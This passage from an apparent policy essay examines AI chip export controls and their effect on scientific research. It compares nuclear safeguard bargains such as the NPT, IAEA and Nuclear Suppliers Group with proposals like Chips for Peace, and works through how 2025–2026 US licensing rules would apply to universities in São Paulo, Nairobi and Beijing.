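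A better answer is retaliation. China's Export Control Law of 2020 allows countermeasures against a country that abuses export controls to endanger China's security, and a state can believe in open trade and still close its market to a country that has closed its own. But retaliation is hard to reconcile with an inalienable right. A physics laboratory in Ohio that needs germanium for a radiation detector is no more responsible for US chip policy than the university in São Paulo is for any smuggling.

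None of this refutes the arguments of Mali or Cuba, which don't supply significant amounts of chips or rare earths. It does suggest testing China's sincerity by asking whether it would let an outside body review its own export refusals.

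## The case for access in exchange for safeguards

Anyone who reviewed Chinese or American export refusals would need a standard for judging them. People who favour access in exchange for safeguards would judge a refusal by whether the applicant had accepted and passed checks that the exporting states announced in advance. An honest applicant could then earn a licence by her own conduct, which she cannot do where officials judge her country as a whole.

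Safeguards also change the sum that led a cautious official to turn away a hundred applicants who each carried a 2 per cent risk of misuse. If a check prevents a share d of misuse, the risk that remains is

p × (1 − d)

and any check that prevents more than half of the misuse brings all hundred below her limit of 1 per cent. She doesn't have to work out which two are dishonest. But the check must deter misuse or stop it in time. An inspector who discovers next year that a cluster has simulated missiles cannot take the results back.

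### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a bargain of this kind for AI and modelled the name on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. The United States and its democratic allies, which dominate the chip supply chain, would found the agreement, and most states willing to keep its terms could join. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, by common safety standards aimed at catastrophes;
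- to share the benefits of AI, especially with members in the Global South, for instance through subsidised use of models, dedicated computing capacity or cash;
- to stop non-members from undermining the agreement, among other things through export controls on chips and perhaps on cloud computing and the weights of risky models.

Shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. The export controls would discourage states from staying out or cheating, because non-members would not have access to frontier chips and models, and members could expel a state that broke the standards.

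Under this plan, nobody would need to inspect the flood model in São Paulo, because O'Keefe leaves models without dangerous capabilities to national law. The university's access to chips might still depend on whether Brazil had joined. That would be better than a finding that Brazil as a whole poses an unacceptable risk of diversion, because Brazil would at least know what to change, but it would still mean judging a scientist by her government.

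O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows exactly what the plan's safety standards should contain, or whether anyone can verify compliance at an acceptable cost. He also leaves open whether only democracies should be able to join.

### Certifying states, sites or chips

Later proposals differ in whom or what they would certify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards and eventually inspect large data centres. Under a companion "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Members would phase this in, starting with a chip registry that could rely on reports from only six companies.

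The words "large quantities" matter a good deal to researchers. Belfield wants small-scale computing mostly left alone, so the agreement might never apply to a university with 64 chips. The American exception for low processing performance worked similarly until November 2026. Exempting small orders is probably the easiest way to treat most scientists equally.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes building the safeguards into the chips. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, and his plan shows more concern for importers. Manufacturers would add tamper-resistant modules that record whether users follow the rules, and governments would allow wider exports of chips that have them. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would verify the records and handle disputes. A user who broke the rules would first face closer monitoring, then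 lose certification, and go before a multilateral body only after serious or repeated violations. Gomes warns that without regional institutions, the Global South could use the verification system but would not help govern it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, contains the strictest version of this exchange. Members could keep using AI chips as long as supervision could verify that the use was permitted. If the treaty's body decided that its methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. An honest laboratory could therefore lose the use of its chips because the inspectors' methods were inadequate.

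Governments have so far preferred bilateral deals, in which a limit on a country's AI computing can easily pass as a safeguard. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards to ensure that neither country overtakes the American lead in AI computing. This is a cap, like BIS's limit on shipments to China and Macau, and no university can satisfy it through its own good conduct.

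### Shared computing and an international laboratory

Exporters can also ship hardware to one trusted site, where researchers use it in person or remotely. Scientists already share computers on a large scale. EGI, a federation that grew out of the computing grid for particle physics, serves more than 160,000 researchers in all disciplines, according to *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026). Cross-border access is one of three priorities in EGI's strategy for 2026 to 2030, but EGI still needs policy and funding instruments to support it.

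CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, adds a condition on use. Its founding convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results. The physicist John Ellis writes in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) that some 12,000 outside researchers from over 100 countries work on its projects. Institutes in countries with a cooperation agreement promise to use the results of the joint work only for non-military purposes. CERN sometimes collaborates with establishments that do some military research, so the promise applies more to the joint work than to the partner's other research.

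Such a laboratory for AI could close the account of anyone who broke the rules, and a poor university using it would need neither a licence nor a power supply for its own chips. But a shared AI cluster would have more military uses than a particle collider. It could run missile simulations as readily as flood forecasts, so its staff would have to check the jobs. The laboratory would also be subject to politics. CERN ended its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, although most of the physicists concerned were not to blame for it.

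### How the nuclear bargain works

Most of these plans borrow from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and, under Article III, accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Every party also promises not to supply these states with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to produce it, unless safeguards apply. The right to peaceful use in Article IV applies "without discrimination", but only to uses consistent with the promise not to acquire weapons. The safeguards must avoid hampering economic development and peaceful cooperation.

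The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige any particular supplier to sell to a state that has accepted safeguards. Article III forbids supply without safeguards, and Article IV calls for the parties to "facilitate" exchange, which is vaguer than a duty to grant a licence. A promise that everyone who passes the same checks gets the same chips would go further than the treaty does.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs the safeguards. Its inspectors start from accountancy. For each facility they compare what should be there with what they find:

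material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If the difference is larger than measurement error can explain, the operator has to explain it. The agency uses seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Gomes explains that routine inspections follow a programme based on the type of facility and the amount of material in it, so they imply no suspicion. The agency can call a special inspection when its other information is not enough.

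The IAEA also has to promote nuclear technology. Its technical cooperation programme, which depends largely on voluntary contributions, supplies equipment, training and experts for work such as radiotherapy, pest control and groundwater studies. This form of access gives recipients the means to do the work, which no licensing rule provides. The agency can also cut back its support selectively. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the agency's board suspended 22 of 55 Iranian projects and let the others continue. O'Keefe notes that some people in the Global South think benefit-sharing programmes like the IAEA's have fallen well short of their aims.

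After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set their own export rules. The group publishes its guidelines, so buyers can read the criteria in advance. Since 1992, members exporting reactors, fuel and other specifically nuclear items have required safeguards on all of the buyer's peaceful nuclear activities. For dual-use items, which are the closer parallel to chips, the guidelines list factors for each supplier to weigh. Suppliers can still refuse a buyer who meets every published criterion.

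### India's exemption and the fuel bank

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats states unequally. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, and the safeguards in Article III bind only the others. India never joined, partly for this reason, and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India alone from its requirement for comprehensive safeguards, so that members could supply India's safeguarded civilian facilities. The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) cites steps that India had taken voluntarily. India had agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, and control its exports.

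India got nuclear trade while keeping its bombs and its uninspected military facilities, whereas Brazil, which has no bomb, has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included Brazil, agreed by consensus to allow India this trade, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The campaign group WILPF deplored American pressure on six governments that had objected, and the Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision a "nonproliferation disaster". India's prime minister welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime" (Outlook India, *Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*).

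Supporters reasonably argued that inspectors would now see reactors that had been closed to them. But Pakistan, which was also outside the treaty and had nuclear weapons, got no such exemption and had little reason to expect that the same conduct would bring the same access. India soon learned that a supplier group's promise guarantees little. In 2011, according to The Hindu, the group barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the treaty, and the Indian government protested that suppliers had to honour the 2008 understanding in full.

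The fuel bank in Kazakhstan addresses a different fear, that suppliers might cut off a state that has done nothing wrong. A state with that fear has a reason to enrich its own uranium, and an enrichment plant can also make material for bombs. The IAEA therefore owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Oskemen for member states that cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. NS Energy reports that voluntary contributions of $150 million paid for it.

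Under the fuel bank's public conditions, as reported by The Astana Times, a state must have comprehensive safeguards in force, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any problem with how the state carries them out. The state must also pay to restock the bank and may not enrich the fuel further without the agency's consent. These terms would exclude India, even though it is exempt from the suppliers' rules. They also give the board some influence over eligibility, because a dispute over a state's record is enough to block a request.

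The IAEA's fuel bank began operating in December 2019, and The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* later reported that nobody had requested any of its fuel. An unused reserve may still reassure people, as unused insurance does, but it is hard to name a state that gave up enrichment because of the bank.

A reserve of computing time in a working data centre would work better than a warehouse of chips. Belfield points out that chips are difficult to stockpile because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. The reserve would be open to a laboratory whose supplier had refused to serve it for reasons unrelated to its conduct, and somebody would have to pay for new chips every few years.

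### Uranium and computing compared

Accountancy works for uranium and plutonium because the material stays behind to be measured. Computing leaves much less. An inspector who counts the university's 64 H100s on the first and last day of a month will find 64 both times, whatever they ran in between. At the theoretical 16-bit rate of 989.4 trillion operations a second, they could have done

64 × 989.4 × 10¹² × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations

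and those operations are gone. What remains is the output, which the owner can copy or delete. Only a record made while the chips were running could show how they were used, and Gomes concedes that verifying such records at scale is still a research problem.

Counting chips is more useful than this suggests, because it limits how much computing the university can do. Belfield puts a frontier training run at about 10²⁶ operations, which would take the 64 chips about fifty years at full speed. To rule out frontier training, an inspector who has counted the chips and knows that the university isn't pooling them with others hardly needs to look at what they run. But the count is almost no help in ruling out weapons design, which may need far less computing. The nuclear analogy therefore works much better for the dangers that worry O'Keefe than for the military uses that BIS cited in 2022.

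The legal basis is weaker for AI too. Nuclear inspectors can enter a country because a treaty obliges its government to admit them, and they look only for diversion to nuclear explosives. Governments have not agreed on which uses of AI to prohibit, and nobody can accept safeguards against a use that exporters have not defined. Some plans have no central enforcer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states verify one another's conduct through features on their chips, and retaliate by other means if one stops complying.

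Even the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, does not settle disputes over whether a state has met the conditions for access. The treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final breakdown to divisions over Iran. Britain said that Iran had failed to cooperate fully with inspectors for over two decades. Iran replied that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked it. The treaty's obligations remain in force despite this, whereas BIS can change an American licensing condition on its own.

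The supply of AI chips looks easier to control than the supply of nuclear technology. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. A handful of governments could therefore apply a common rule to nearly the whole market. But they also have less need to offer buyers anything in return for accepting safeguards. Nuclear importers had some bargaining power because a state that failed to get a reactor from one country could often try another.

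The suppliers' leverage may not last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from further developing advanced AI. O'Keefe thinks the agreement he proposes would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and had not joined. Exporters who want safeguards in exchange for access therefore have a reason to make the offer while buyers still need their exports.

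### Objections from importers and exporters

Importers object that inspections are intrusive and that the leading states would write the rules. Companies also worry about intrusion. Belfield recalls that American drug makers lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. He would limit inspections to the largest clusters and perhaps to randomly chosen chips, to check for tampering with their monitoring features. Nearly every university would therefore avoid inspection.

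The complaint about who makes the rules is harder to answer. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) places the development and governance of AI within "existing structural imbalances", and a bargain designed by the chip producers would start from the same imbalances. *Chips for Peace* is in one respect fairer than the nuclear treaty, since the United States would have to regulate its own developers by the common standards. But the penalty for breaking them is expulsion, which is a far greater threat to Brazil than to the United States, whose companies design the chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off the United States, though neither is likely to try.

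Belfield answers that importers are already subject to export controls, and that his agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain access. He was writing in 2024, when the controls cut China off from advanced chips. Since January 2026 BIS has considered some sales to China case by case, so his answer is now weaker for China. It still applies to Brazil, where universities cannot remove the licence requirement by agreeing to checks.

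Exporters complain that safeguards cover only what the recipient declares. In the 1980s Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitted inspectors to its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. A hidden computing cluster leaves no such traces, although the electricity used by a very large one makes it hard to hide.

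Proponents can reply that chips are easier to track than uranium, because uranium is mined in many countries and almost every advanced chip comes from a known factory. If a registry shows that a country received 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,000 at declared sites, they know that 1,000 are unaccounted for. But the checks would reveal least in China, the country that most worries American officials, because it also makes chips of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) adds that buyers there can redirect chips after import, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that civilian and military work overlap.

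A state might also comply for years, collect its chips and then leave the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared export list under an international licensing authority and finds that it would be difficult to protect such an arrangement against a country that later breaks it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness, since a party may withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. However, chips age, so a state that left would fall behind without new ones.

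O'Keefe wants shared benefits that a state cannot keep if it leaves the arrangement. This favours logging in to a shared data centre over owning chips, because the operator can close an account overnight. The flood forecasters in São Paulo would get their computing time without a licence, but they could lose it during the rainy season if Brazil's government had a dispute with the data centre's host.

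## What present rules allow researchers, and whether they hold research back

No exporting government now offers the flood forecasters a bargain of this kind. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest. It would have allowed more chips for buyers who accepted security conditions, but BIS never enforced it. The rule that replaced it on 19 November 2026 is stricter on a university in São Paulo than the old one would have been, but does not restrict one in Nairobi. How much this matters for science depends on how far licences, rather than lack of money, keep researchers from computing power.

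### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. It was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying large clusters of chips to "entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Eighteen close allies could buy with few limits, and arms-embargoed countries stayed shut out. For the roughly 120 countries in between, including Brazil and Kenya, BIS set a ceiling of 790 million TPP per country up to 2027, which comes to

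790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A company could go beyond the ceiling if BIS had approved the security of its data centres in advance.

Most scientists would never have come near these limits, because orders within the small-order exception, about 1,700 H100s a year for each customer, did not count towards the national ceiling. The White House said the great majority of chip orders fell below the small-order limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. São Paulo's 64 chips would have used less than 4 per cent of that limit. The national ceiling could still have affected the university indirectly, for instance by stopping a cloud company from building in Brazil.

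The same rule required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. Hardly any university trains models of that size, and the control did not apply to the open models that most academics download. It might have hindered researchers abroad if an American developer wanted to give them unpublished weights, for example to study how the model works inside. Since the control ended, whether to share such weights has been mostly the developer's decision, subject to sanctions and the weapons-related rules.

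Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another year and a half. This caused trouble for exporters because the rule had moved an older requirement to a different part of the regulations. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any organisation with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever it operated. Holland & Knight (2026) report that people asked BIS whether this requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, a year after the question arose, BIS confirmed that it did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

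### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the country ceilings, the small-order exception and the weights control. Losing the exception makes no difference to most of the world, because BIS also removed the worldwide licence requirement. The exception would have helped in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS now requires a licence even for small orders. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 45 destinations now need a licence whoever the buyer is, up from about 40.

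The rule's other main control concerns data centres that supply computing to customers from Macau or a D:5 country. It sets a limit of 12 million TPP on what a data centre makes available to such customers at once. This is less than half the old small-order allowance, but that allowance applied to what one customer bought in a year.

Lawyers' accounts of the rule mention no exemption for research. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Legal 500 both describe only one use-based exclusion from the data-centre control, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content. BIS excluded these systems on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese video app may therefore be able to rent thousands of chips in Europe to recommend videos, if the supplier reports the arrangement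 to BIS. A climate institute in Beijing that wants the same chips has no comparable exclusion, although its model may be just as harmless.

It is also unclear whether a university counts as one of the "companies" whose computing BIS wants to limit. BIS uses that word in the rule's summary, but the preamble says the control covers computing for "an entity". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also refers to entities. A public university is an entity, though few people would call it a company. A careful supplier will assume that universities count, since a wrong guess could breach the regulations. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so a university association could still ask for a definition or an exemption.

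Chinese universities that want to buy chips for use in China come under BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It introduced case-by-case review only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. One condition is that buyers screen their remote users, so a research group that normally gives visiting colleagues a login would have to check each of them first.

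BIS did not extend this easier review to the other countries in group D:5, and according to Katten it still presumes denial for direct sales to them. The group includes Haiti, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A hospital researcher in Kinshasa therefore has a worse chance of getting an H200 than one in Shanghai, even though American officials regard China as their main rival in AI and do not see the Congo as a rival. BIS presumes approval for most sales to the United Arab Emirates, and buyers it has already approved need no licence. This ranking is hard to defend as equal treatment of researchers, because it follows American relations with their governments.

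### Buying 64 H100s in São Paulo and in Nairobi

The São Paulo university needs a licence for its order, even though it would use the chips to forecast floods. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement depends on the chips' destination, "regardless of their use". BIS reviews applications case by case, and a good purpose may help. But the factors that National Law Review lists are the effect on American security and foreign policy, the quality of Brazil's export controls, and Brazil's cooperation with BIS on enforcement, and the university has no control over the last two.

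The licence also covers transfers within Brazil. If the university later wanted to pass sixteen of the chips to a partner in Recife, the new user would probably need authorisation too. Scientists who are used to lending equipment may not expect this.

The university has a way round the licence. An American cloud company can bring the same chips to its own data centre in São Paulo without one, as long as the exporter reports to BIS each month, and can rent them to the university. The Brazilian team can then run its model, but it does not own the machine and pays by the hour. Suppose that an H100 costs $30,000 to buy and $2.50 an hour to rent. (Real prices vary a good deal.) The 64 chips would cost $1.92 million to buy. Renting them around the clock would cost

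64 × 24 × $2.50 = $3,840 a day

so the rent would match the purchase price after 500 days, leaving aside the servers, electricity and staff that an owner also pays for. For a project of a few months, renting is cheaper anyway and the licence is irrelevant. It matters for a laboratory that expects to use its chips heavily for years.

A delay costs less than a refusal. Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS had taken 38 days on average to decide applications in the 2023 financial year, and had refused 2 per cent of nearly 38,000. Renting chips during a 38-day wait would cost the university about $146,000, or 8 per cent of the price of buying them. The regulations generally give BIS 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the president, and renting for that long would cost about $346,000. However, the 38-day average and the 2 per cent refusal rate cover every kind of controlled item,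 and most are much less sensitive than an H100. Reuters also reported a backlog in 2025 that one official called the longest in more than thirty years. In early December 2026 the requirement for Brazil was two weeks old, too new to provide useful figures of its own.

A university in Nairobi can probably buy the same 64 chips without a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the destination requirement applies to the five new countries and to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Kenya is not in D:5, according to Katten's list, and it was not in D:1 (national security) or D:4 (missile technology) when BIS revised its chip controls in 2025. Its neighbours Somalia and South Sudan are in D:5.

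The seller would still have to check for prohibited users and, according to Katten, tell the Kenyan university in writing that some later uses would need American permission. This warning should rarely matter to the university, because its whole cluster has only about a million TPP. It could not supply 12 million TPP to anyone, even if it gave a Chinese partner every chip.

The Kenyan university's main difficulty is money. At the same assumed price, it too needs $1.92 million for the chips, before paying for servers, networking and a building. The chips alone would draw 45 kilowatts at full load, and a power cut during a training run can lose hours of work. The university's freedom from licensing may also end, because the November rule lets the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other officials, add countries to the five. If resellers began using Nairobi as a route to China, the university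 could end up in the same position as São Paulo's without having done anything differently.

### Renting 500 H100s from Beijing

If a university in Beijing rented 500 H100s in a data centre in Frankfurt, it would have access to about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the 12 million limit. Whether the data centre needs a licence may still depend partly on who else rents there. WilmerHale says that BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at one data centre, or at several that share work as a single system. If that means adding customers together, a Chinese games company that rented another 258 H100s would take the total over the limit. Katten advises operators to track computing "per customer group", which suggests a separate count for each customer and its affiliates. On that reading, the university would stay below the limit however much unrelated customers rented.

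An older control, section 744.23 of the regulations, may apply to the university even if it is the only Chinese customer. BIS now interprets it as covering a data centre's main remote user, which according to Holland & Knight means one that uses more than half of the total computing. Because the threshold is a share, a customer of a small data centre can exceed it with very few chips. The table shows how the two controls would apply to the same 500 H100s.

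| H100s in the data centre | Rented by the university | Rented by other Chinese customers | Above 12 million TPP? | Above half of the computing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 | No (7.9 million) | No (5%) |
| 10,000 | 500 | 300 | Yes, if BIS adds customers together (12.7 million) | No (5%) |
| 900 | 500 | 0 | No (7.9 million) | Yes (56%) |

The university would do best to rent from a very large provider with few other Chinese customers, but it may be unable to find out who the other customers are. The type of chip also matters, because if the university asked for 500 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, it would need 18 million TPP and exceed the limit by itself.

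The supplier or the data centre would have to get the licence from the American government. BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, which Legal 500 takes to mean that it will be open to granting them. BIS generally presumes denial for chips exported directly to organisations based in D:5 countries, and it might do the same for a university that counts as the main user under section 744.23. A data centre that was already above the new limit when the rule appeared has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. It could also end its contract with a university, since the contract is probably worth less to it than the legal advice would cost.

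Some lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to do all this. BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale points out that BIS supported a bill to give it authority over remote use, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past data-centre deals "significant but contestable". A court might agree with these lawyers, but a data-centre operator in Frankfurt is unlikely to sue for the sake of one university.

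The Beijing university could rent the same 500 chips in Virginia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the new control, as written, does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not left the country. A Chinese scientist may therefore find it easier to use American chips in America than in Germany. An American provider can still turn the university away. Some Chinese universities, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, are on the Entity List, which makes providers more cautious about serving them.

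### Joint training and chip design

The data-centre control can also affect researchers outside China who work with Chinese colleagues. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that the control covers a customer from elsewhere who is "training SI models for, or participating in the training of SI models for" a D:5 company. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order substituted for AI.) For example, a German university might book 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, to train a climate model with a Chinese university. If the Chinese partner counts as a company and the work is partly for it, the project would seem to need a licence even if no Chinese researcher logs in.

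BIS's wording also covers customers who provide models to D:5 companies. It is unclear whether this includes publishing model weights, which a Chinese company can download like anyone else. Published information lies outside the export regulations, as the opening section explained, but the November rule controls the chips used to make the model. If BIS treated publication as providing a model to China, a large part of open research on big clusters would need a licence. That would be surprising, since BIS has just dropped its control on weights, and the agency could rule it out with a one-sentence clarification.

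For a shared facility like the one described in the previous section, screening is the larger burden. A chip supplier must now be able to show BIS that the data centre checks whether D:5 interests own or control any of its customers. If the data centre cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. A cloud company has staff for this, but a research federation with tens of thousands of users from hundreds of institutes would have to hire them, or limit access for Chinese institutes to avoid the question.

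Researchers who design chips face a separate problem. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for others, must presume that certain advanced processors it produces are controlled data-centre chips. According to National Law Review, the November rule removed two ways of overcoming this presumption for designers in the five newly controlled countries, among others, so these designers generally need BIS approval or authorisation. A group in Kuala Lumpur that wants a Taiwanese foundry to make its experimental processor might have to prove that the chip is not a rival to the H100. This will probably affect few academic groups, because most make their prototypes with older, cheaper processes that the presumption does not cover.

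### Who has computing power, and why

Universities complained about a shortage of computing power long before the November rule, including in the United States, where they need no export licence. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at 3 or lower out of 5, and only about a tenth had H100s. The sample was small and self-selected, so it cannot represent the world's scientists, and researchers who felt short of chips may have been more likely to reply. But the American government evidently saw the same problem, since it launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give its own researchers computing time.

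The same study also tested how much could be done with a few chips. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, had trained it on 64 chips in three days. By choosing efficient settings, Khandelwal's team found that it could reproduce the model on 4 chips in 18 days. In chip-days, that is

64 × 3 = 192 against 4 × 18 = 72

A university that cannot get 64 chips can still do much of the same work, though more slowly, if it has people who know how to tune the training. A doctoral student there may run one experiment a month while a richer group runs six. Training a frontier model would be out of reach even with 64 chips.

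A shortage of skilled people may limit AI research more than a shortage of chips. Musser and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in the United States for Georgetown University's *"The Main Resource Is the Human"*, and most did not name computing as the main constraint on their work. The survey predates the boom that followed ChatGPT, and researchers in a rich country may take for granted computers that others lack. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that chip licences are the main barrier to scientific discovery.

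Location is where inequality between countries shows most clearly. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, used information from the big cloud companies to map where they offer AI chips for rent, and found them in little more than thirty countries. That leaves about 160 countries with none. Before November 2026, American rules required a licence for about 40 destinations whoever the buyer was. Even if every one of those 40 had been among the countries without AI chips for rent, about 120 would have lacked them for some other reason, such as expensive electricity, weak demand or poor connections. (The map leaves out clusters that universities and governments run for themselves, so the real picture is a little less bleak.)

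This sum does not cover the 40 themselves, of which China is the most important. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 large AI systems and found that 75 per cent of their computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. They also found that companies' share had doubled since 2019, to 80 per cent. The Chinese figure may be low because of the controls, or because Chinese owners have become secretive about their machines, perhaps also because of the controls. Either is possible, since the dataset covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing. Companies' share would have grown even without licensing, because few universities can spend a billion dollars on a computer.

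The best testimony that the controls hold anyone back comes from a company. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been his firm's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He had a reason to say this, because it made his engineers' achievements look greater, but a rich buyer in a controlled market would also be expected to have that problem. Chinese universities seldom have that much money. In January 2024, Reuters reviewed public tenders and found that Tsinghua University had bought about 80 of NVIDIA's A100 chips after the United States banned their sale to China. That is enough for many academic projects but far too few for a frontier model. The tenders do not show how many more chips Tsinghua would have bought at the normal price, so they are not enough to measure the loss to its research.

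### Visas, sanctions and collaboration with China

Studies of scientific collaboration with China find damage, but some of it came before the chip controls. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese students and scientists with similar people before and after relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the country afterwards. Researchers in China also cited American work much less, although Americans did not cite Chinese work less. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by between 2 and 6 per cent, while that of scientists in China did not change on average.

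All this happened at least three years before October 2022, when BIS first restricted AI chips, so chip licences cannot have caused it. Any study that finds fewer joint papers after 2022 has to account for the decline that had already begun. Visa restrictions also contribute. Since June 2020 the United States has refused entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it links to military-civil fusion, and an export licence is no use to a student who cannot enter the country.

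Financial sanctions can cut off even researchers who don't want chips. In July 2019 GitHub, the American site where most programmers share their code, restricted the accounts of users in Iran to comply with sanctions. An Iranian doctoral student could lose access to her own private code. GitHub restored full service in January 2021 after the US Treasury granted it a licence, without any change to the export rules for hardware. Looser chip rules would do little for Iranian scientists generally as long as no bank will handle the payment.

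### How to measure the effect of a licence

None of these studies isolates the effect of chip licences on research. Comparing the number of computers in different countries would not isolate it either, because countries can lack computers for different reasons. If a study found few H100s in both Kenya and Sudan, the shortage would reflect poverty in Kenya, but a combination of poverty, war, sanctions and licensing in Sudan.

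The November rule does create an opportunity, because it changed the law for Brazil and left Argentina and Chile alone. If researchers recorded how much computing universities in each country used before and after, they could estimate the effect of the licence as

(Brazil after − Brazil before) − (Argentina after − Argentina before)

A worldwide fall in chip prices or a new generation of chips would affect both countries and so cancel out in the comparison. Suppose that over two years the average Brazilian laboratory went from 40 chips to 44, and the average Argentine one from 20 to 30. The comparison predicts that the Brazilian laboratory would have gained ten chips, but it gained four, so the estimated effect of the licence would be six fewer chips per laboratory.

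The method assumes that the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when one of them has a budget crisis. BIS also chose its five countries because it saw a risk of diversion there, and four of them have had a data-centre boom that their neighbours have not, so Brazil is the better test. Researchers would also have to count rented chips, or a university that moved from buying to renting would appear to have stopped computing. They would have to begin soon, because the "before" figures are easiest to collect while system administrators still remember what they had in October.

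## Whether controls can tell peaceful research from prohibited use

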